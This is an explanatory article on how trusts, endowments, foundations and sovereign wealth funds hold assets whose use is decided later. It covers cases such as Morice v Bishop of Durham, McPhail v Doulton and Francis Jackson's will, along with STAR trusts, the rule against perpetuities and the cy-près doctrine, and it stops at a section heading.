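# Trusts, endowments and sovereign wealth funds that hold assets for purposes decided later

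## Holding assets before their use is decided

Trusts, endowments, foundations and sovereign wealth funds hold and invest wealth for the good of others. Most begin with a stated use, such as a scholarship or a hospital, but some do not. A grandmother may set money aside for grandchildren whose needs nobody can yet foresee, and a state may save its oil income years before its citizens agree on how to spend it. In other cases the founder (whoever supplies the assets and sets the first terms) named a use that has since disappeared, though the money remains. Until a use is decided, a custodian holds and manages the assets under a duty to others. The custodian may be a single trustee, a board or a central bank.

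### Trusts, endowments, foundations and sovereign wealth funds

Suppose Anna transfers $100,000 to her friend Ben, with written instructions to hold it for her two grandchildren and to pay for their education. Anna has created a trust, Ben is its trustee and the grandchildren are its beneficiaries. The money is now in Ben's name and he decides how to invest it, but he may not spend it on himself. Britain's tax authority says in *TSEM1004*, a page of its guidance on trusts, that a trust is a relationship and not a legal person. Ben therefore owns the $100,000 himself, rather than a company called "the trust" owning it, and he must hold it on the terms Anna set.

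Several protections separate this from a gift to Ben. Under an international convention that Parliament brought into British law with the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, the money forms a fund separate from the trustee's own estate. If Ben goes bankrupt, his creditors have no claim on it, and if he dies or divorces, it does not pass to his heirs or his spouse. The grandchildren can sue him for breaking the terms, even after he has left the post. Anna often cannot, and Robert Sitkoff notes in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (2004) that traditional American doctrine gives the founder of a private trust no power to enforce its terms.

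If Anna had given the money to relieve poverty in her town, no particular person would have had a claim to it. Relieving poverty is a charitable purpose, meaning one that the law accepts as benefiting the public, and a trust may serve such a purpose without named beneficiaries. When there are none, somebody else must police the trustee. *Charitable purposes; enforcement*, a section of Vermont's trust law, allows the founder, the attorney general, a fellow trustee or a person with a special interest in the trust to go to court.

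An endowment is a fund whose owner keeps and invests the capital and spends only part of its value each year. Universities hold many of the best-known ones. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* covered 657 American colleges, universities and related foundations, whose endowments held $944.3 billion in mid-2025. The institutions withdrew $33.4 billion over the fiscal year, and their spending rates averaged 4.9 percent.

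A foundation is an organization that pays for charitable work, usually from its own endowment. Private non-operating foundations mostly make grants to others, operating foundations run their own programs, and community foundations pool gifts from many donors for one area. The 115 foundations in Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Flash Statistics Report* (2026), 95 of them private and non-operating, held $255 billion at the end of 2025. The mean foundation held $2.2 billion and the median $422 million, because a few very large ones account for much of the total.

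States do something similar on a larger scale through sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that they own. Norway and many other states built theirs from oil or mineral income, but the money can also come from budget surpluses and the sale of state companies. In 2008 the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds, a group of 26 countries with such funds, agreed on a voluntary code called the *Santiago Principles*. The group's definition includes funds used to steady a government's budget, to save or to pay for development. It excludes pension funds for government employees and the currency reserves that central banks hold for monetary policy. Das, in *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, puts sovereign wealth funds' assets at about 12 percent of global GDP, up from 3 to 4 percent when the group drafted the code.

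### Four degrees of openness

These arrangements differ in how much the founder leaves undecided. Under the most restrictive, the founder fixes a purpose that changes only if it fails. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to a board of trustees for books, newspapers and lectures that would turn public opinion against slavery. While a Massachusetts court was considering his will, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. In *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), the court held that the gift survived and directed the money to the education and support of formerly enslaved people. It relied on cy-près, the doctrine that allows a court to redirect a charitable gift to a use close to the founder's when the original one fails.

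Other founders name a broad class of purposes and let the custodians choose among them. The same judges accepted that trustees of a charitable gift may select its particular objects. One of the lawyers before them cited a broad English gift in *Nightingale v. Goulburn*, where the money was for the "benefit and advantage of Great Britain". Vermont's statute covers charitable trusts whose terms state no particular purpose. The trustee may choose one if the terms allow it, and otherwise the probate court may. The choice must fit the founder's intention as far as it can be discovered.

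A founder can also name the beneficiaries and let them decide how to use the money. Jackson did this in another part of his will, which gave his daughter Eliza Eddy the income from a third of his remaining estate for life, with no instruction on how to spend it. In many family trusts, the founder names only a group, typically her descendants, and the trustee decides from time to time who receives how much. *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand* (Hirsch and Wang, 1992) describes this as control by "a living (not a dead) hand".

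Finally, some funds have no stated use at all. The Alaska Permanent Fund comes close. Under the constitutional text in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Our History*, the state must invest the principal, and the income goes into the general budget unless a law provides otherwise. A government can leave the spending open and still meet the Santiago Principles, under which a fund's policy purpose should be clear and public, because "saving for later generations" is a reason to hold money that does not specify how to use it. Private founders have less freedom, because the convention in the *Recognition of Trusts Act* covers assets that a trustee controls for a beneficiary or for a specified purpose, and an arrangement with neither would fall outside it.

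### Reasons to decide later, and the cost

The most common reason for waiting is probably that money arrives before people agree on how to use it, as with an oil discovery or a sudden business fortune. Alaska's fund received its first deposit in 1977, at the start of a four-year argument over whether to run it as an investment fund or a development bank. Without a fund, the money tends to go to whoever already has a plan for it.

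People who decide later may also know more. A grandmother writing her will cannot tell which of her grandchildren will fall ill or lose a business. If she fixes equal shares, some will get more than they need and others less. If a trustee can instead respond to needs as they appear, the family in effect has mutual insurance. Hirsch and Wang point out that commercial insurers rarely sell such broad cover, because the people who most expect trouble would be the keenest to buy it. The argument also applies to public purposes, though less well, because a trustee can observe the troubles of a dozen relatives far more easily than a board can judge the needs of a whole society.

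Delay can also avoid conflict. Groups that would never agree on how to spend a sum may agree to save it, because saving does not rule out any group's preferred use. But according to Hirsch and Wang, people should welcome a shared pool before they know how they will fare, and the more fortunate will want to leave it once they know. If a founder postpones the rules for sharing as well as the payments, the people who eventually write those rules will already know what they stand to lose.

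While the money is held, the people it could have helped go without, and some needs do not last. Jackson left a further $2,000 for the benefit of fugitive slaves. His executor asked the court whether the gifts were valid, some of his relatives contested them, and the lawyers argued the case in 1863, 1865 and 1866. By the time the judges settled what to do with the money, slavery had ended, and the $2,000 went to poor people of African descent in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery. Jackson did not choose this delay, but a founder who chooses to wait also risks being too late to help the people she had in mind.

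Hirsch and Wang discuss the objection that beneficiaries who can count on a reserve to rescue them may work less or take bigger risks, although they suspect that critics exaggerate the problem. Managers also charge fees for as long as the fund exists. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if investment growth and a better-informed choice together outweigh the good the money would have done sooner, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

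### Fidelity, dead-hand control and capture

One way to judge such an arrangement is by its fidelity, the degree to which the assets end up serving the purposes or people for which the custodian held them. Fidelity is harder to judge when founders and beneficiaries want different things. Anna wanted to pay for education, but at 25, one of her grandchildren would rather open a restaurant. In Sitkoff's analysis, the trustee is an agent with two principals. He owes loyalty to the founder's original wishes, which becomes harder to check as time passes because a dead founder cannot clarify or complain. He also owes loyalty to the beneficiaries, who bear the gains and losses without managing the money. Sitkoff finds that American law generally has the trustee do the best he can for the beneficiaries within the founder's limits, so Anna's trustee would not pay for the restaurant. English law does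 not necessarily give the founder that priority. Where the founder set few limits, the beneficiaries' interests are almost the only standard left, and where there are no named beneficiaries either, it is hard to say what a faithful custodian would do.

Dead-hand control occurs when a founder's terms bind later generations and the founder can no longer revise them. Hirsch and Wang object to discussions that consider only how long the terms last. What the terms restrict also matters. A founder may dictate how later owners use a property, how trustees invest it, or who receives it, and each kind of restriction does a different kind of harm. Giving trustees wide discretion reduces this control but does not remove it. The trustee of a family trust may respond to every change in the family's fortunes, but can pay only the people whom the founder included.

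The third danger is capture, in which those who manage a fund or have power over it divert it to their own ends. Examples include theft, excessive fees and a government's use of a savings fund to help it win an election. The law provides some minimum protection. Sitkoff explains that a founder may excuse her trustee from many particular duties but cannot authorize him to act in bad faith. He quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's view that a trust without any binding obligation on the trustee is "a trust in name only". Charities are more exposed to capture than family trusts because they lack beneficiaries with money at stake and a right to sue. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* attributes weak oversight partly to strict rules on who may sue, and proposes that charities or their founders hire independent monitors with the power to do so.

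It is difficult to do well on all three tests at once, because the tight terms that guard against capture also strengthen the dead hand. Suppose Anna had written that Ben may pay only tuition bills from one named college. Ben would have almost no room to cheat, and a grandchild could prove a breach from the bank statements. But if the college closed, or if a grandchild needed surgery, the terms would prevent Ben from helping. Suppose instead that she had told him to spend the money on the grandchildren as he thought best. Ben could then pay for the surgery, but he could also hire his brother as the family's education consultant, and a grandchild would struggle to show that he had done anything wrong.

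Jackson's will raised this difficulty. He had told his trustees to spend the antislavery money at their discretion, "without any responsibility to any one". Lawyers for some of his heirs argued that a court could not control a trust with such uncertain means, and that the gift was therefore void. The judges upheld it, but they required a court-approved scheme for the money before the trustees received any. The heirs' lawyers also argued that Jackson had wanted to free slaves, not to educate, feed or clothe them, so abolition had achieved his purpose and left the trustees nothing to do. The judges read his intention more broadly, though neither reading is absurd.

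Similar problems arise for artificial intelligence, because some proposals would have AI systems gather resources while people work out what they value. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) calls such resources "flexible influence", meaning wealth and power that people can use for purposes they choose later. An AI system that gathered them would be a custodian for people who might not yet know what to ask it to do.

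## How much the law lets a founder leave undecided

Under traditional English trust law, a founder cannot leave money to a trustee with only the instruction to do something good with it. The leading authority is *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, which the High Court of Chancery heard in 1804 and again on appeal in 1805. Ann Cracherode's will gave legacies to her relatives and others, and left the rest of her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham. After paying her debts and the legacies, he was to spend what remained on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Her next of kin asked the court to declare the gift to the bishop void, and the bishop said he claimed nothing for himself.

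The bishop admitted that he held the money for others, so the court had to decide who they were. The family's lawyers conceded that "benevolence" might mean charity, but said that "liberality" could not. They pointed out that people had once counted gladiator fights as liberality, and that a modern trustee might count an exhibition of paintings. If the bishop could spend any of the money outside charity, the whole gift had to fail. The other side replied that courts had upheld vaguer gifts. One founder had left money to the poor in general, and the court had used it to support 40 poor boys at Christ's Hospital, a charitable school.

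Sir William Grant, the judge who first decided *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, ruled that the bishop must hand the money to Cracherode's next of kin. If no court could control how the bishop spent the money, he would in effect own it, but Cracherode had plainly meant him to be a trustee. Every trust that is not charitable therefore needs "somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the ruling on appeal. He reasoned that a court must be able to correct a trustee who misbehaves and to carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies, and it can do neither if it cannot tell what the trust is for.

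Suppose Anna had told Ben to spend her $100,000 on "worthwhile things" and he bought a racehorse. Nobody could sue him, because she hadn't promised the money to anyone. Even if somebody could, a judge would have no way to decide whether a racehorse was worthwhile.

The rule can defeat the wishes of a founder who chose her trustee carefully and would have trusted him with the decision. A single word can also make a gift void. In *Chichester Diocesan Foundation v Simpson and Others* (1944), a testator had left most of his estate to "charitable or benevolent objects in England" for his executors to select. The House of Lords held the gift void because the "or" allowed the executors to choose objects that were benevolent but not charitable.

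### Leaving the choice within charity

If Cracherode had written "charity" instead, the bishop could have chosen the objects himself. Grant accepted that overly general wording does not invalidate a charitable gift, since the court or the Crown can decide how to apply it. Eldon added that the trustees of such a gift must keep to charity in the legal sense, which then meant the purposes listed in a statute of 1601 and others analogous to them.

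American courts use a similar list, set out in *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of a CALI law textbook. It covers education, religion, health, the relief of poverty, government or municipal purposes, and anything else that benefits the community. A trustee who may choose any purpose on that list has a great deal of freedom, but a judge can still tell that Ben's racehorse is not on it, and the attorney general can take Ben to court.

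The same chapter reprints a case about Joseph How, a sea captain from Portland, Maine, who died in 1870. He left his estate to found a home for poor sailors and told his executor to use it in whatever way would do them the most good. In 1912, his heirs argued that the trust was too indefinite and the money too little to carry it out. As with Francis Jackson's antislavery money, the court upheld the open-ended gift by supervising how it was used. The trustee could help sailors directly or pay a society that did so, but a judge would first decide who received the income.

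### Leaving the choice among people

In a discretionary trust, such as many family trusts, the founder names a group and lets the trustee decide each member's share. Until 1970, English courts upheld such a trust only if someone could list every member of the group.

*McPhail v Doulton* (1970), a House of Lords case also known as *Re Baden's Deed Trusts (No 1)*, concerned a fund that Bertram Baden had set up in 1941 for the staff of the company Matthew Hall. The trustees were to spend the income on grants, at their absolute discretion, to employees, former employees, and the relatives and dependants of either. Baden died in 1960, and his executors claimed the fund for his estate. They argued the deed was void for uncertainty, and it would have been hard to list every relative of every former employee.

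Much of the argument was about whether Baden had created a trust or a power. The trustee of a discretionary trust chooses the recipients but must distribute the property, while the holder of a mere power need not distribute it. Courts had required a full list of possible recipients only for trusts. For a power, it was enough that they could tell whether any given person was in the group. Two lower courts had held that Baden created a power, which gave the fund a better chance of surviving.

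The House of Lords decided that it was a trust, because the deed used the word "shall" in requiring the trustees to apply the income. That should have helped the executors, but the House also ruled that trusts and powers must pass the same test. Lord Wilberforce said it must be certain that "any given individual is or is not a member of the class". The House sent the case back to a lower court to apply this test, and in 1972 the Court of Appeal upheld the fund.

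One argument for the old list requirement was that if trustees refused to act, a court could only divide the money equally, and would need every name to do so. Wilberforce thought that Baden had certainly not wanted equal shares, and that they might benefit nobody. According to *McPhail v Doulton (on appeal from In re Baden's Deed Trusts)*, a summary of the ruling, he suggested that a court could appoint new trustees, have representatives of the group prepare a scheme, or direct a distribution itself. Trustees did not need a list either, because they could survey the group by category and then pick individuals by need or qualification.

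A trust for "Anna's descendants" easily passes this test, but a trust for "people who have been kind to Anna" probably fails, because nobody could say whether a neighbor who once lent her an umbrella qualifies. Wilberforce also warned that a group can be so large that a private trust for it is unworkable and therefore void. So a founder probably cannot avoid the rule in *Morice* by naming all of humanity as her beneficiaries.

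### Powers of appointment and letters of wishes

A power of appointment is a right to choose who will receive someone else's property. Anna might leave her daughter Clara the income from a fund for life, and let Clara choose in her own will which of Clara's children should have the capital. If Clara makes no choice, the capital goes to whomever Anna named as a fallback. A relative, a trustee or an adviser can hold the power, and some deeds let the trustee add beneficiaries from outside the family.

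A power to add anyone as a beneficiary often does not get a trustee around *Morice*, even though it appears to let the trustee send the money almost anywhere. The Privy Council's decision in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022) shows why. YC and YT Wang, the brothers who built Taiwan's Formosa Plastics Group, had two trusts set up in Bermuda on the same day in 2001. One was for their children and later descendants. The other had no beneficiaries and served purposes that included the company's growth and "improving the standard of living for mankind". The family trust's deed let its trustee add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons".

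YC Wang's daughter Susan, a director of the trustee company, said that by 2005 the brothers had decided their children no longer needed a trust because they would inherit plenty anyway. The company made the purpose trust's trustee a beneficiary, excluded the whole family, and transferred the entire fund to the purpose trust. The fund was worth about $560 million by the time Bermuda's Court of Appeal heard the dispute. That court approved the transfer, but the Privy Council in London, Bermuda's final court of appeal, reversed the decision.

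The judges agreed that the words of the deed were wide enough to allow the transfer. But a trustee may use a power only for the purpose for which the founder granted it, and the purpose of this trust was to benefit the family. The court determines that purpose from the deed and the circumstances when the founder made it, so the brothers' later change of mind made no difference. The judges held the transfer void even on the assumption that Susan Wang's account was true.

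The family's lawyers proposed an absolute rule against changing a trust's foundations. The judges rejected it because some founders do intend to allow fundamental change, so a trustee may sometimes be able to replace every beneficiary. A founder who wants her trustee to have that much freedom should make this clear at the outset.

Founders often guide a trustee with a letter of wishes, which describes how they would like him to use his discretion but does not bind him. The Global Legal Post's *Cayman Islands* notes that a founder can update the letter. Anna might write in 2026 that university costs should come first, and in 2035 that a grandchild's illness matters more. Ben should consider both letters, but the decision remains his. In the Wang case, the Privy Council said that a letter can help to show what the trustee's powers are for only if it was written at about the same time as the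 deed. The trustee may still consider a later letter when he decides whom to pay.

### Purpose trusts with an enforcer

Some legislatures have relaxed the rule in *Morice*. Many American states now allow a trustee to choose a lawful non-charitable purpose, but only for a limited number of years. Bermuda has allowed non-charitable purpose trusts since 1989. The Cayman Islands went further in 1997 with the STAR trust, named after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law. Under the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020), such a trust may serve people, purposes or both. The purposes can be of any number or kind, as long as they are lawful and not contrary to public policy.

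The drafters created a post called the enforcer to meet Grant's demand for somebody who can sue. The founder names one or more enforcers in the trust's terms or says how to appoint them, and a court can appoint one if necessary. An enforcer can inspect the trust's documents and sue the trustee much as a beneficiary of an ordinary trust could. Beneficiaries of a STAR trust have these rights only if they are also enforcers. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) describes a case in which a judge assumed that some beneficiaries could speak for a trust's interests, then found that he had no proper basis for assuming so because only the enforcer could enforce the trust.

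The statute backs this up with criminal penalties. If no suitable enforcer is left, the trustee must apply to the court within 30 days and faces a $10,000 fine for knowingly failing to do so. A trustee who accepts property without taking steps to ensure that the founder understands who can enforce the trust can go to prison for up to five years.

A STAR trust can be valid even if its purposes are vague. Its terms may let the trustee or someone else decide what an unclear purpose means, and typically do, according to Mourant's *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*. Otherwise, a court can rewrite the trust or decide on a plan for running it. The court may declare the trust void for unclear purposes only if it cannot work out the founder's general intent. Cracherode's gift would probably have survived under these rules if she had named an enforcer and let the bishop decide what "liberality" meant.

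An enforcer may lose nothing if the trustee wastes the fund, and the founder can choose a friend who is reluctant to sue. The people who might have benefited then have to rely on that enforcer.

### The rule against perpetuities

The rule against perpetuities limits how long a founder can delay the point at which an interest in property "vests", meaning that someone becomes definitely entitled to it. The traditional deadline is 21 years after the death of some person who was alive when the founder created the interest, according to a bill analysis from the Texas Legislative Reference Library.

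Suppose Anna dies in 2026 and her will leaves a fund to the first child of her daughter Clara to reach 30. Clara has no children yet. She might have a baby in 2030 and die in 2031. The permitted period would then end in 2052, 21 years after her death, but the child would not turn 30 until 2060. Under the traditional rule, the gift is void from the start because this could happen, even if Clara lives to 95. If Anna had chosen 21 instead of 30, the gift would have been valid, because any child of Clara's who reaches 21 must do so within 21 years of Clara's death.

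Many legislatures have softened the rule. Bermuda adopted a "wait and see" approach, under which a gift fails only if it actually misses the deadline. Others have replaced the calculation with a fixed period, such as 125 years in England. Viehman estimates in *Texas's New Rule Against Perpetuities* that the old Texas rule allowed a trust to last about 110 years at most. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the rule against perpetuities* raised the limit to 300 years for trusts that take effect on or after September 1, 2021.

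In the Cayman Islands, founders can avoid the time limit. Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025) explains that STAR trusts have no time limit and that founders of other new trusts can now opt out of the limit. In March 2026, the law firm Harneys obtained a court order that lifted the limit for an existing trust. Exploring Offshore Litigation's *Into Perpetuity* (2026) describes this as apparently the first successful application of its kind.

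Charities are exempt from much of the rule against perpetuities, so a charitable trust can last forever. The public benefits from the money, and a court can redirect it if the original purpose fails, so an outdated instruction does less damage than it would in a family trust. In Texas, the exemption covers charitable trusts generally. In England, it covers property that passes from one charity to another. The Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) describe a painting that passes from charity A to charity B if A fails to display it to the public. Charity B can claim the painting however many years have passed. But if a private family holds the painting first, a later gift to charity must meet the rule's deadline. Separate rules may limit how long trustees can save income instead of spending it.

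### A million dollars for every American

Charles Walker, a Texan who died in March 2000, left a handwritten will that ran into several of these rules at once. His executor, Frost National Bank, was to sell a piece of land and invest the proceeds in government or municipal bonds as the "James Madison Fund". The fund was ultimately meant to provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American aged 18 or older. Walker calculated that $1 million growing at 6 percent a year would be enough after about 346 years. His arithmetic was sound, since the fund would by then hold about $570 trillion, enough for 570 million people. But he did not allow for inflation, which at 3 percent a year would leave each million able to buy only what about $36 bought when he died.

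Once the fund reached $15 million, the bank would hand it to the secretary of the treasury. The president, the vice president and the speaker of the House would be permanent trustees, and Congress would write the final rules for distributing the money. Walker insisted that nobody should lose a share because of race, religion, marital status, sexual preference or wealth.

Three people who challenged the will argued that the fund broke the rule against perpetuities and was void, so the money should go to Walker's heirs. The Texas attorney general replied that Walker had shown a general charitable intent, so the rule did not apply and the court could use cy-près to adapt the gift. The trial court agreed and modified the trust, and the challengers appealed.

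The appeals court ruled against the attorney general in an opinion that CALI reprints. The judges said that making individuals richer is generous but not charitable unless it also serves the community as a whole. They relied on a standard legal example, in which a fund that pays a sum every year to each inhabitant of a city, rich or poor, is not charitable even though everybody gains. Walker had not considered whether the recipients needed the money, and they could spend it on anything, including things that harmed the community.

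Because the trust was not charitable, the rule against perpetuities applied, and the trust broke it by lasting indefinitely. A Texas statute allowed judges to rewrite a non-charitable trust to fit within the time limit, so instead of giving the land to the heirs, the court sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether this trust could be rewritten that way. If it could not, the trust would be void.

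Walker's mistake was to combine a private benefit with an indefinite wait. The judges did not object to letting Congress write the rules later. If he had limited the fund to relieving poverty, it would probably have qualified as a charity, and Congress might still have had several centuries to decide the details.

### Companies and what they give up

A founder can avoid most of these limits by using a company. A trustee must hold property for somebody or for a recognized purpose, but a company owns its property itself and does not need a charitable purpose. Suppose Anna puts her $100,000 into a company whose governing documents allow any lawful activity. The directors could invest the money for 50 years and then build a library, and the shareholders could change the documents in the meantime. The company can also exist indefinitely without breaking the rule against perpetuities, because it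 already owns the money and nobody is waiting for an interest to vest.

A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible still, because its owners can set most of its rules in a private agreement. In Delaware, the agreement can even remove the managers' duties of loyalty and care, but not the implied promise to act in good faith. A founder can therefore give an LLC's managers more freedom than she could give a trustee.

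Under this arrangement, Anna's grandchildren could not sue if the directors spent the money badly, unless they owned shares or had a contract. The attorney general would not normally step in unless the company was a charity. The owners could vote to abandon the library and pay the money to themselves, and their creditors or heirs could end up with the shares.

By 2000, the Wang brothers controlled investment companies that held Formosa shares worth about $1.8 billion. According to Susan Wang's evidence to the Privy Council, neither brother wanted those shares to pass to his heirs as part of his estate. They moved several of the companies into a purpose trust, so that a trustee owned the companies and the companies still owned the shares. A founder who combines a company with a purpose trust in this way keeps much of the company's flexibility, but the trustee who holds the company's shares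 must still answer to somebody.

A founder who uses a trust can thus leave a great deal undecided, but she must limit the uses in a way a judge can recognize, and somebody must be able to sue a trustee who goes beyond those limits. These requirements don't ensure that the trustee will choose well. If he has a free choice among hospitals and honestly picks one that does little good, he has broken no rule, and a court will probably leave his decision alone.

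## Changing a charitable purpose: the cy-près doctrine

Charitable trusts can outlast the problems their founders wanted to solve. Queen Elizabeth I established a hospital for forty lepers, but by the time Lord Eldon heard a case about it, leprosy had almost disappeared from England and the hospital was down to three members. According to *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, Eldon approved a plan for a general infirmary that would give preference to any lepers who applied, rather than let the land pass to the Crown or the founder's heirs. He was applying the cy-près doctrine, named after a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

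### From application to new purpose

Trustees usually start a cy-près case. In England and Wales, the *Charities Act 2011* requires trustees whose purpose has failed to seek another effective charitable use for the property. They can apply to a court or to the Charity Commission, the regulator, and either can approve a new purpose. The attorney general can apply too. American trustees normally go to court, where the attorney general represents the public. The founder often has no role. Leslie notes in *Time to Sever the Dead Hand* (2012) that most American states do not let donors enforce the restrictions on their gifts unless they kept a right to take the property back, though some courts have made exceptions.

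The applicant must show that the purpose has failed. Under the traditional American rule, which Lopez (2009) describes in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, a purpose fails when carrying it out is unlawful, impossible or impracticable. A judge may not redirect a gift just because she has thought of a better use for it.

Traditionally, the applicant must also show that the founder had a "general charitable intent". Suppose Anna leaves $100,000 to her town's school for the deaf, which later closes. The court can send the money to another school if she wanted to help deaf children in general, but not if she cared only about that school, perhaps because her brother taught there.

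Founders seldom explain which they meant, so judges look for clues in the rest of the will and in the circumstances of the gift. In 1723, Thomas Betton left half of a fund's income to free British slaves in Turkey and Barbary, and a quarter to charity schools in and around London. A century later, the trustees could find few slaves to free, and the income had piled up. The courts took Betton's gift to the London schools as a guide to his wishes and directed the surplus to charity schools across England and Wales.

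If the court finds no general intent, the money goes back to the founder, her heirs or whoever inherits the rest of her estate. One Englishman left a legacy, payable after his wife's death, to continue *The Voice of Humanity*, a periodical about the protection of animals. No issue had appeared for nearly a year when he made his will, and by the time his widow died, 20 years later, the association behind it no longer existed. The judge held that the man had meant to support the publication and not its principles, so the gift lapsed. The judge added that he would have redirected the money if the periodical had closed after the will was made. Courts are more reluctant to return a gift once it has taken effect.

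If an English charity's appeal for a specific purpose fails, Parliament lets it keep gifts that are too small or too anonymous to be worth returning. Since October 2022, the charity can generally put gifts of £120 or less to another charitable use, unless the donor asked in writing for the money back. The same is true of coins from collecting boxes. The trustees can choose the new use by majority vote, but they need the Charity Commission's consent if more than £1,000 is involved.

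In larger cases, the court approves a plan called a scheme. The parties often propose rival schemes, and the older judges compared them by how closely each matched the original purpose. In *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, the English appeal judge Lewison (2023) recounts an 1873 case about money for people imprisoned for debt. The judge refused to let it fund a school for convicts' children, partly because he saw "no trace" of a wish to help children or support education.

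Cy-près lets a court change a trust's purpose, while a separate doctrine, equitable deviation, lets it change only how the trustees run the trust. Francis Jackson, for example, told the treasurer of one of his funds to invest it in bank or railroad shares. If those shares had become a hopeless investment, a court could have let the treasurer buy something else for the same purpose. Lopez explains that deviation does not require proof of general charitable intent. It requires only that following the instruction would be impossible or illegal, or would seriously damage the founder's purpose because of unforeseen circumstances. Courts have struggled to tell the two doctrines apart, and some that did not recognize cy-près have changed purposes under the name of deviation.

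### A Jewish bequest and a Christian preacher

English judges and the Crown used to share the work of redirecting charitable gifts, and the Crown did not have to consider what the founder wanted. In *Da Costa v De Pas* (1754), a Jewish founder had left £1,200 for a room where Jews could study their religion. English law did not then uphold gifts that supported Judaism, so the trust failed. Instead of returning the money to the founder's estate, the court asked the king to choose another use. He gave it to a foundling hospital to support a preacher and teach the children Christianity.

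The Crown had this power when a gift was charitable but illegal, or when the founder left money to charity in general without appointing a trustee. The boundary was unclear, and courts sometimes decided cases themselves even though the Crown had decided similar ones. Lord Eldon narrowed the Crown's role in *Moggridge v Thackwell* (1802). A woman had left the rest of her estate to James Vaston to give to charities of his choice, and had recommended poor clergymen with large families. Vaston died before she did. Eldon held that Vaston was only her means of carrying out a charitable intention, so a court could carry it out without him.

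Cases like *Da Costa* gave cy-près a terrible reputation in the United States. According to Lopez, courts in 15 states had considered the doctrine by 1860, and courts in ten of those states had rejected it. In 1832, Pennsylvania's supreme court called it "grossly revolting to the public sense of justice". Many American judges treated cy-près as a royal privilege and overlooked the courts' separate power to carry out a founder's intentions.

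### Abolition, women's rights and Francis Jackson's will

The lawyers for Jackson's heirs relied on this reputation when they contested his will in Massachusetts. Justice Gray, who wrote the judgment in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, agreed that no court in a republic could do what the king had done in *Da Costa*. But he found that English courts had supervised charitable trusts, guided by the founder's intention, long before anyone confused this with the Crown's power, and that a Massachusetts court could do the same.

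Jackson had also left $5,000 for women's rights, in addition to the $10,000 for antislavery work and the $2,000 for fugitive slaves. The rest of his estate was to support his three children for life, and most of it would eventually go to the same causes. The court first had to decide whether each gift was charitable under the law as it stood when he died.

The antislavery gift was a borderline case. Gray accepted that a trust aimed only at political agitation or changing the law could not be a charity. But Jackson had asked his trustees to "create a public sentiment" against slavery, and Gray read the planned books, newspapers and lectures as moral education that might persuade owners to free their slaves voluntarily. He also noted that the English statute of 1601 covered the relief of prisoners and captives. The trustees could not lawfully have helped fugitives escape, but they could have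 fed and clothed those who had already escaped, or bought their freedom.

Gray held that abolition had not ended these gifts, because Jackson had wanted to educate the public and improve the lives of Black Americans, and neither task was finished. Jackson had also hoped that the board would become permanent. The closest precedent was the will of Lady Mico, who left £1,000 in 1670 "to redeem poor slaves". By 1827, the fund had grown a hundredfold. Parliament abolished slavery in the British colonies before a proposal to buy the freedom of slaves there could be carried out, and the court approved schools for the freed people instead.

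Gray sent Jackson's case to John Codman, a court officer, to settle the new uses. Four of the seven trustees of the antislavery gift wanted to spend part of it on the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a New York weekly that sold no more than 3,000 copies. The other three wanted all of it to go to the New England branch of the American Freedmen's Union Commission, which ran schools across the South. Codman sided with the three. The newspaper matched the methods Jackson had listed, but slavery had ended without its help, and Codman thought that educating freed people was the nearest thing to freeing them. The court agreed, overruling most of the trustees Jackson had chosen to use their discretion, but it let the trustees decide when to pay the commission and how much at a time. Codman confined the money for fugitives to the Boston area because only $1,049.90 of it was left.

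The women's rights gift, which asked Wendell Phillips, Lucy Stone and Susan B. Anthony to secure laws that would let women vote, hold office and control property, failed. Gray ruled that a gift "aiming directly and exclusively to change the laws" was not charitable, whatever the judges thought of the cause. Cy-près could not save it, because the doctrine applies only to charitable gifts. Jackson had already handed over the $5,000 during his lifetime. The larger loss to the women's cause was a third of his remaining estate, which would now go to his heirs after the deaths of his daughter Eliza Eddy and her daughter Lizzie Bacon.

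The distinction between the two causes is thin. The trustees for women's rights were also supposed to publish books and hold lectures, and a constitutional amendment, rather than a change of heart among slave owners, abolished slavery. Gray's reasoning suggests the women's rights gift might well have survived if Jackson had asked for public sentiment in favor of those rights.

### Section 413 and the problem of waste

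The Uniform Trust Code, a model law published in 2000 for American states to adopt, makes it easier to redirect a gift. Lopez counted 21 jurisdictions that had adopted it by the time he wrote. Section 413 keeps the three traditional grounds for cy-près and adds a fourth, that the purpose has become "wasteful". Suppose Anna leaves $50 million to maintain a single drinking fountain. Her trustees can do this forever, so the purpose is neither impossible nor unlawful, but nearly all of the money would benefit no one. Section 413 lets a court put the money to a better use. The Maine Legislature's version, *§413. Cy pres*, does not define waste, so judges must decide how wasteful a purpose has to be.

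Lopez explains that under the code, courts also now presume that a founder had a general charitable intent, and anyone who opposes cy-près must prove otherwise. When there is little evidence either way, the money now stays with charity instead of going to the heirs. The new purpose now only has to be consistent with the founder's charitable purposes, rather than as near as possible to the old one.

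A founder can still write that the money should go to her family if the purpose fails. Under Maine's version, such a clause overrides the court's power to keep the money in charity only if the property is to return to a founder who is still alive, or if fewer than 50 years have passed since she created the trust.

### The English test and the National Fund

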